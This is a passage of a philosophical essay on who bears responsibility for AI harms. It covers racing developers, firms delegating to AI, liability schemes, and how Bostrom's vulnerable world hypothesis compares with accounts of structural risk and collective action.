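In his book *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher of law Christopher Kutz argues that a person can also share responsibility for what a group does by intentionally taking part in its project, even if the result would have been the same without her. This covers the sixth person at the cliff. It is harder to apply to the Sunday driver, who isn't taking part in any project to warm the planet, and to most firms that delegate, for the same reason.

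### When the group decides what no member wants

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organization can be an agent with its own judgments and can be responsible for what it does. One of their reasons is that a group can reach a conclusion that its members reject. Suppose three directors of an AI company agree to release a model if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

| | Was the testing thorough? | Do the safeguards work? | Is the model secure against theft? | Is it ready to release? |
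|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company releases it |

All three directors think the model isn't ready, but under their rule the company releases it. If the model then causes a disaster, each director can truthfully say that she thought the release was a mistake. Pettit has called this kind of case a problem of "no hands".

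In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees argue that such conclusions are too hasty. In this example, the directors chose the voting rule, and any of them could have pointed out that nobody wanted the result. Their *Voids or Fragmentation* (2017) shows that, in many situations where no one person dictates the decision, a group can guarantee that somebody is responsible only by allowing different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. One director might be responsible for the poor testing and another for the weak security, with nobody responsible for the disaster as a whole.

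An organization can at least pay compensation and change its rules, but thousands of unconnected firms share no bank account or board through which to do either. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people is not an agent and so cannot bear any responsibility beyond that of its members. On this view, List and Pettit's answer applies to each company that delegates but not to all of them together.

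### Four people who use or build AI

How much the problem of many hands matters depends on which decision and which harm we are judging. Thompson recommends describing the outcome as specifically as possible. It may be impossible to say who caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but much easier to say who skipped the usual precautions at the well.

*A chief executive cuts testing to match a rival, and the model causes a catastrophe that the tests would have prevented.* This is hardly a many-hands case, because she knew that less testing meant more risk, she could have refused to cut it, and refusing would have prevented the catastrophe. She can't appeal to Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, because her contribution was not negligible. On Broome's view, she was at fault before anything went wrong. If she raised the chance of killing 1.2 billion people by one percentage point, she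 caused 12 million expected deaths. The company may be responsible too, but that doesn't excuse her. Confused lines of authority could make it harder to establish who gave the order, but the company could have fixed that.

*An engineer at the same company writes part of the training software.* She is one of hundreds, and the company could replace her. Sinnott-Armstrong might say that she did not cause the catastrophe. Broome would ask how much her work raised the risk, which might be very little. Kutz's view gives the strongest reason to hold her partly responsible, since she deliberately joined a project she knew was dangerous, even though she didn't want the catastrophe. Her share of the responsibility would be much larger if she had known about the missing tests and kept quiet. Her responsibility is difficult to judge because so many people contributed, but we can still hold the company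 and its chief executive responsible.

If a firm lets AI choose whom to hire and the system rejects a qualified applicant because of her age, the firm should answer for it, and perhaps its supplier should too. The firm's responsibility for a general loss of human influence is much less clear. It shares no project with the other firms that delegate, so Kutz's account doesn't easily apply. The expected harm from its own delegation is unknown, and the loss might have happened without it. This is a many-hands case in Thompson's broad sense, but it may not be one on van de Poel's stricter definition, because there might be no group that we could hold responsible either. The firm's main duty may therefore be about the future, such as supporting common rules on delegation even if it can't afford to follow them alone.

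*A minister lets AI decide claims for benefits.* He has to answer to parliament for wrongful refusals, and shouldn't be able to avoid this by blaming the software. But this is also a many-hands case, because if the state eventually stops depending on its citizens, his decision will have been one of many made by different ministers over decades, and some of those decisions will have improved public services. Unlike the hiring firm, he belongs to a government that can set a limit for all its ministries. List and Pettit's view therefore applies more easily to him, at least within one country, and his duty to propose such a limit is stronger because he has more power to bring it about.

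### "If we stop, someone worse will continue"

A developer might accept all this and still say that a more reckless rival would have taken its place. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies both include provisions about less careful competitors, so this defence already matters in practice.

Thompson rejects the simpler excuse that "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If that excused one person, it would also excuse her replacement, and eventually everyone. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had nothing else been enough to produce it. If this test is extended to groups, each of the hundred firms is a cause of their shared loss, because each would have been necessary if only 59 others had delegated.

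Sinnott-Armstrong would accept the conclusion Thompson finds absurd, at least in some cases. He imagines an airport so full of loud conversations that some passengers miss their flights. He thinks one more person does nothing wrong by talking loudly if everyone else will anyway. That is plausible for one talker in a crowd, but much less plausible for a developer that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

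The claim that a rival would be *worse* is different because, if true, it can justify continuing. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 10 per cent chance. If the careful developer finishes first, the rival gives up, but if the careful developer stops, the rival might finish. Continuing then lowers the risk only if the rival would be more than 50 per cent likely to finish once the careful developer stopped.

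If the careful developer cuts its testing to keep up and its risk rises to 9 per cent, the rival must be more than 90 per cent likely to finish for the defence to work. A developer that copies its rival's methods therefore gradually loses its reason for staying in the race.

The defence also assumes that, by continuing, the careful developer prevents the rival from releasing its system. If the rival will release it anyway, and the two systems fail independently, continuing raises the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 14.5 per cent. Two developers may each use this defence against the other, but at most one of them can be right. In Gan's model of a three-way race, one developer's restraint reduced the total risk, so a developer can't assume that its restraint would be useless.

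When the rival would be equally dangerous and is certain to go ahead, the defence only lessens blame. Thompson compares officials who say they had no choice to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain's options are bad, but he still chooses between them, so we should judge him by the options he had. A developer that couldn't stop the race might still have been able to keep its tests, publish its results or ask for a rule that bound its rivals too. If it did none of these, the rival's recklessness does little to excuse it.

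The minister can hardly use the defence, because no rival ministry will take over his country's benefits system if he keeps human staff. His successor might automate it, but that gives the minister no reason to do it first.

### Who pays?

The law can make someone pay without settling who was morally to blame. Under strict liability, for example, a company pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that researchers have focused on preventing AI harms and too little on what should happen afterwards. People who sue over AI often struggle to prove what went wrong inside an opaque system made by several companies. The European Union has revised its product liability law partly to make such proof easier, but it never adopted a separate proposed directive on AI liability.

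Most liability law also stops at national borders. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. If he had sued, a court would have had to decide which country's law applied and how far an American developer was responsible for the chatbot's words. Responsibility is even harder to assign when a supply chain is involved. If a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model and it gives dangerous advice, the local firm may be clearly liable, while the American developer's liability is unsettled.

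Tran looks to other industries for solutions. Governments and companies have set up funds to compensate people injured by vaccines, and nuclear treaties provide for payments after an accident. A similar fund for AI could pay victims without making them prove which company was at fault. But if every developer paid the same amount regardless of its safety record, the fund would weaken their incentive to be careful.

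These schemes work best when the victims are easy to identify and the losses are easy to estimate. For instance, insurers have started to cover financial losses from chatbot errors. In Tran's classification, gradual disempowerment would belong with environmental degradation, among the complex, slow-developing harms that insurers handle badly. A worker whose vote and labour had lost their power over several decades would have no particular company to sue and no obvious sum to claim.

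A sudden catastrophe might be easier to trace, but compensation would be nearly meaningless. If a company worth $1 trillion killed 1.2 billion people, it would have less than $850 to pay for each death, and there might be no courts left to award the money. Liability could help only by changing the company's behaviour beforehand. But a company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a thousand times worse. Tran doubts that rival states will agree on a global system soon, and doesn't propose a specific design.

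Thompson would give particular people responsibility for the future. An organization should appoint overseers to look for faults in how it makes decisions and to correct them or recommend changes. If they neglect this job and a disaster follows, we will know whom to blame, however many other people contributed. Overseers need to be independent, but they also need inside knowledge, which often comes from friendships with the people they oversee. The outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit will probably face this conflict. It isn't yet clear who would appoint overseers for delegation across a whole economy, or which decisions they could stop.

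## What does the vulnerable world framing add to accounts of structural risk and collective action?

Describing AI development as a vulnerability in Bostrom's sense adds a strong claim about how likely disaster is, a minimum size for the disaster, and some guidance on which remedies suit a few actors and which suit many. Much of the rest already appears in work on structural risk, which explains how a situation can push sensible people into dangerous choices, and in work on collective action, which explains when competitors cooperate. For AI, the guidance on remedies is probably the most useful addition, and the claim about likelihood is the hardest to support.

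### Structural risk

People often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses it unethically, and accidents, where a system does something its makers didn't intend. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that this leaves out structural risks, which arise when a technology changes people's circumstances and incentives. They give the example of railways in 1914. On one prominent account, railways helped cause the First World War because their timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as designed.

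Existing incentives can also make AI more dangerous. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone despite detecting them early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

An AI race resembles the Uber case because competition leads developers to accept known dangers. With delegation, AI and the market influence each other. AI changes the market by making it cheaper to replace people, and the changed market pushes other firms to use more AI.

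The Uber crash was also an accident in the ordinary sense, so "structural" seems to be a better label for a type of cause than for a separate type of disaster. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the category would have vague boundaries if it covered only risks where structural causes are especially important. The word can also mislead people about blame. Commenting on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah wrote that "structural" sounds to him as if no specific person or organization was in the wrong. That may be true of most firms that delegate, but an executive who skips tests to match a rival is in the wrong.

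Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would barely change the risk. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Bostrom makes nearly the same point about Type-2b vulnerabilities, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe apply it to a few nuclear powers as well as to whole labour markets.

### Collective action

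*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) defines collective action as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. Economists and political scientists study what each agent gains from cooperating and how to change those gains.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply this approach to AI companies. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators give companies reasons to make safe products. Those reasons may be weaker for AI, because customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is and because some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. Competition then gives each company a reason to hurry. Askell and colleagues believe that many companies would still prefer to be careful if their rivals were, and they list five conditions that would help:

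- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone is careful.
- A company that is careful alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that is reckless alone doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if everyone is reckless.

An invented example shows how these conditions combine. Suppose two companies each get 10 if both are careful and 4 if both are reckless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the other gets 8. A company does better by being careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. Changing any of these payoffs changes how sure it must be.

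| Change to the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Both careful: 12 each instead of 10 | 50% |
| Careful alone: 3 instead of 0 | 33% |
| Reckless alone: 6 instead of 8 | 50% |
| Both reckless: 1 each instead of 4 | 33% |

If the payoff for being reckless alone were 11, no amount of trust would make caution the better choice, and the companies would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The collective-action approach is useful for an AI race because it identifies several things that a government or the companies could change.

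Its conclusions depend on getting the payoffs right, though. Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but accept that it may bring none, since later entrants can learn from the leader's research. They also note that the race may have no finish line, with companies trying to stay ahead indefinitely. The Bennett School's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) challenges the idea that AI is a zero-sum competition.

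Delegation is harder to analyse in this way. De Neufville explains in his 2021 summary of his paper with Baum that cooperation depends partly on whether people can be excluded from a benefit they didn't help produce. A firm keeps the savings from its own delegation, but it also benefits if other firms hold back and people stay in control, so it has a reason to leave the restraint to others. Nobody knows how much control people lose with each decision to delegate, so we can't work out the payoffs.

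### What changes if we call it a vulnerability?

The table compares how the three accounts treat racing and delegation.

| | Structural risk | Collective action | Vulnerable world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | Competition pushes developers to accept more danger | Developers might be careful if they could trust one another | A few actors could each cause devastation |
| Delegation | AI changes the market, which pushes firms to use more AI | Firms keep the savings and share the loss of control | Many small decisions might add up to devastation |
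| Size of the harm | Any | Any | At least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity |
| Main remedy | Norms and institutions that change everyone's behaviour together | Different payoffs, through regulation, markets or self-organization | Much stronger policing, global governance or both |

A race that raised the chance of disaster from 1 to 2 per cent could be both a structural risk and a collective action problem. Bostrom's hypothesis also requires devastation to be extremely likely unless the world leaves its default condition. Calling delegation a Type-2b vulnerability is therefore a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. If the mix of regulation, markets and self-organization that De Neufville and Baum recommend kept delegation safe under the present world order, delegation would still have been a collective action problem, but not one of Bostrom's vulnerabilities.

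The prediction also makes the duration of the danger important. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when a dangerous capability arrives and closes if affordable protection is developed. Suppose AI creates a 2 per cent chance of devastation each year, and ordinary regulation halves it. If the danger lasts a century, regulation lowers the total risk from 87 to 63 per cent, so devastation remains more likely than not. If a reliable safety method ends the danger after 20 years, regulation lowers the total risk from 33 to 18 per cent. Modest measures are much more attractive in the second case because they only have to work until the safety method arrives.

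The vulnerable world framing adds a threshold for harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples of structural harm range from monopolies and lost privacy to nuclear war. Bostrom's threshold separates nuclear war from the others, which matters when someone proposes a remedy as drastic as world government. But the threshold doesn't predict anything, and other writers draw the line elsewhere. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a widespread risk catastrophic when it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population. If automation ruined the livelihoods of 900 million people across the world without killing them or reducing output, it would meet their standard but probably not Bostrom's.

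The vulnerable world framing separates risks that depend on a few powerful actors from risks that depend on many. Bostrom thinks that making even a few powerful states more peaceful could help greatly with a Type-2a vulnerability, but that a similar change in a few people would hardly affect a Type-2b one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't make this distinction, so it is a useful addition to their account. It adds less to the collective-action approach, since de Neufville and Baum already ask whether a result depends on one actor or on many.

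The number of actors needed to cause the harm also affects how strict a rule has to be. Suppose five developers promise not to release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of breaking the promise. There is a 41 per cent chance that at least one does, and one could be enough for a catastrophe. Now suppose the hundred firms in the earlier example promise not to delegate, with the same chance of cheating. About ten will probably cheat, but the loss occurs only if 60 do, which is almost impossible. An agreement among many firms may be harder to reach, but it can still prevent the loss after many more violations.

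Bostrom makes a similar point about his hypothetical case of worse global warming. Dangerous emissions take time to build up, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape punishment. The same approach would be useless against a developer whose first violation destroyed civilization.

This guidance holds only if cheating doesn't spread. If each firm that delegates makes it harder for the others to hold back, ten violations could lead to twenty and then to sixty. Bostrom accepts that some Type-2b cases, such as his runaway mob, might require much stronger surveillance and social control.

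The number of actors is only a rough guide to how much one actor's restraint matters. In Gan's model, a developer's restraint can lose much of its value even when it has only a handful of rivals. It is also possible for one firm among thousands to influence the rest.

### What the framing leaves out

Bostrom's definition refers to a combined effect but doesn't describe the process that produces it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends heavily on feedback between the economy, culture and the state, and the definition is no help in finding where to interrupt that feedback. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's questions are more useful for this because they cover both how technology changes institutions and how institutions change the use of technology.

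The definition also does not cover a danger that changes type over time. The murderous regimes that Bostrom treats as Type-2a could arise this way. Today mass killing would usually provoke revolts and wreck the economy, but he notes that an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. A country might acquire these through many small decisions to automate, each made by someone who did not want to make mass killing easier. A government that waited for a Type-2a vulnerability to appear would miss the period when it was easiest to prevent.

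Bostrom adds that the same technology could weaken a ruler's reasons for killing people, since an AI police force could keep order without killing and automation could make everyone rich at little cost. This is a reason to worry less about mass murder, but not about people losing influence.

The risk depends on who the actors are as well as how many there are. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that in a race without a finish line, a developer with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Two races with five developers each could therefore be very different if only one had a clear leader. Similarly, counting the actors that delegate to AI treats a hospital and an army as equivalent.

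Some losses also fall outside Bostrom's two measures of devastation. Grey and Segerie describe "ikigai risks", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life, in which people are safe and comfortable but AI does everything that used to give their lives meaning. The existential version of the hypothesis might cover such a loss if it permanently ruined humanity's potential, but applying it would require first deciding what that potential was.

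### Hanson, Nielsen and Manheim

In a 2018 blog post responding to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson was sceptical of the claim that technology was letting individuals and small groups do ever more damage, because he had never seen a data series that showed it. He cited Anders Sandberg, who found that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar.

Hanson's objection applies mainly to easy nukes and other Type-1 cases, because a Type-2b vulnerability doesn't need any individual to become more destructive. But his demand for data is reasonable for AI too, and defenders of the delegation argument can't yet meet it. The available figures show more automation but don't measure any loss of human control.

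Hanson also warned that "bad cases make bad law". It may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that stronger government would prevent against unlikely disasters it would cause. Bostrom accepts that a world government could become permanently committed to a harmful ideology, and he doesn't claim his argument settles whether to have one. But he argues against simply waiting because cooperation is slow. The world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear arms during the Cold War, and decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

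AI makes Hanson's worry more serious. To illustrate very strong policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI classifies what they do and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. Such a system might catch someone building a weapon, but it would be close to self-defeating as protection against a gradual loss of control to AI, because it would delegate much of the policing to AI. Bostrom doesn't propose it for every vulnerability, and he acknowledges in a note that stronger policing or global governance could in theory make civilization more vulnerable overall.

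Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. Even if someone invented a cheap technology that destroyed civilization, this wouldn't prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. He contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the default condition. Many reasonable views about AI fall on a continuum between the two. Someone who thinks that delegation has a 20 per cent chance of ending in devastation has good reason to worry, but hasn't shown that devastation is the default.

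Nielsen also argues that a technology's danger depends on what surrounds it. Fire is less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building laws. Similarly, the same level of AI might be safe in a country that still trained doctors and civil servants but disastrous in one that had stopped. It is therefore misleading to look for a single level of AI at which the world becomes vulnerable, unless "technology" includes institutions, as it does in Bostrom's broad use of the word.

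Nielsen suggests considering an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, to make companies pay for the harm they do to others. This is an ordinary collective-action remedy and requires no new world order. It would be easier to apply to present harms than to future ones. It would be especially hard to apply to delegation, since the government wouldn't know how much to charge a hospital for replacing its radiologists.

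David Manheim's fragile world hypothesis, published in 2020, builds on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. Manheim argues that a certain kind of complexity can itself create risk, because failures in different parts of a society can interact. If such fragility is inevitable, as he suggests it may be, a fragile world is one kind of vulnerable world. It could collapse even if no single invention caused the collapse. The idea fits delegation well because a society that relied on AI for its hospitals, banks and power supply could suffer many failures at once. It is less relevant to scenarios in which everything keeps working but people lose their influence.

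Fragility can also call for different remedies than harmful incentives do. A global rule could help if the main danger is that people have incentives to do harm. If the main danger is interdependence, it may be more useful to keep spare staff, separate systems and ways of working without AI. A single global system for controlling AI could make a fragile world worse if everyone came to depend on it and it failed.
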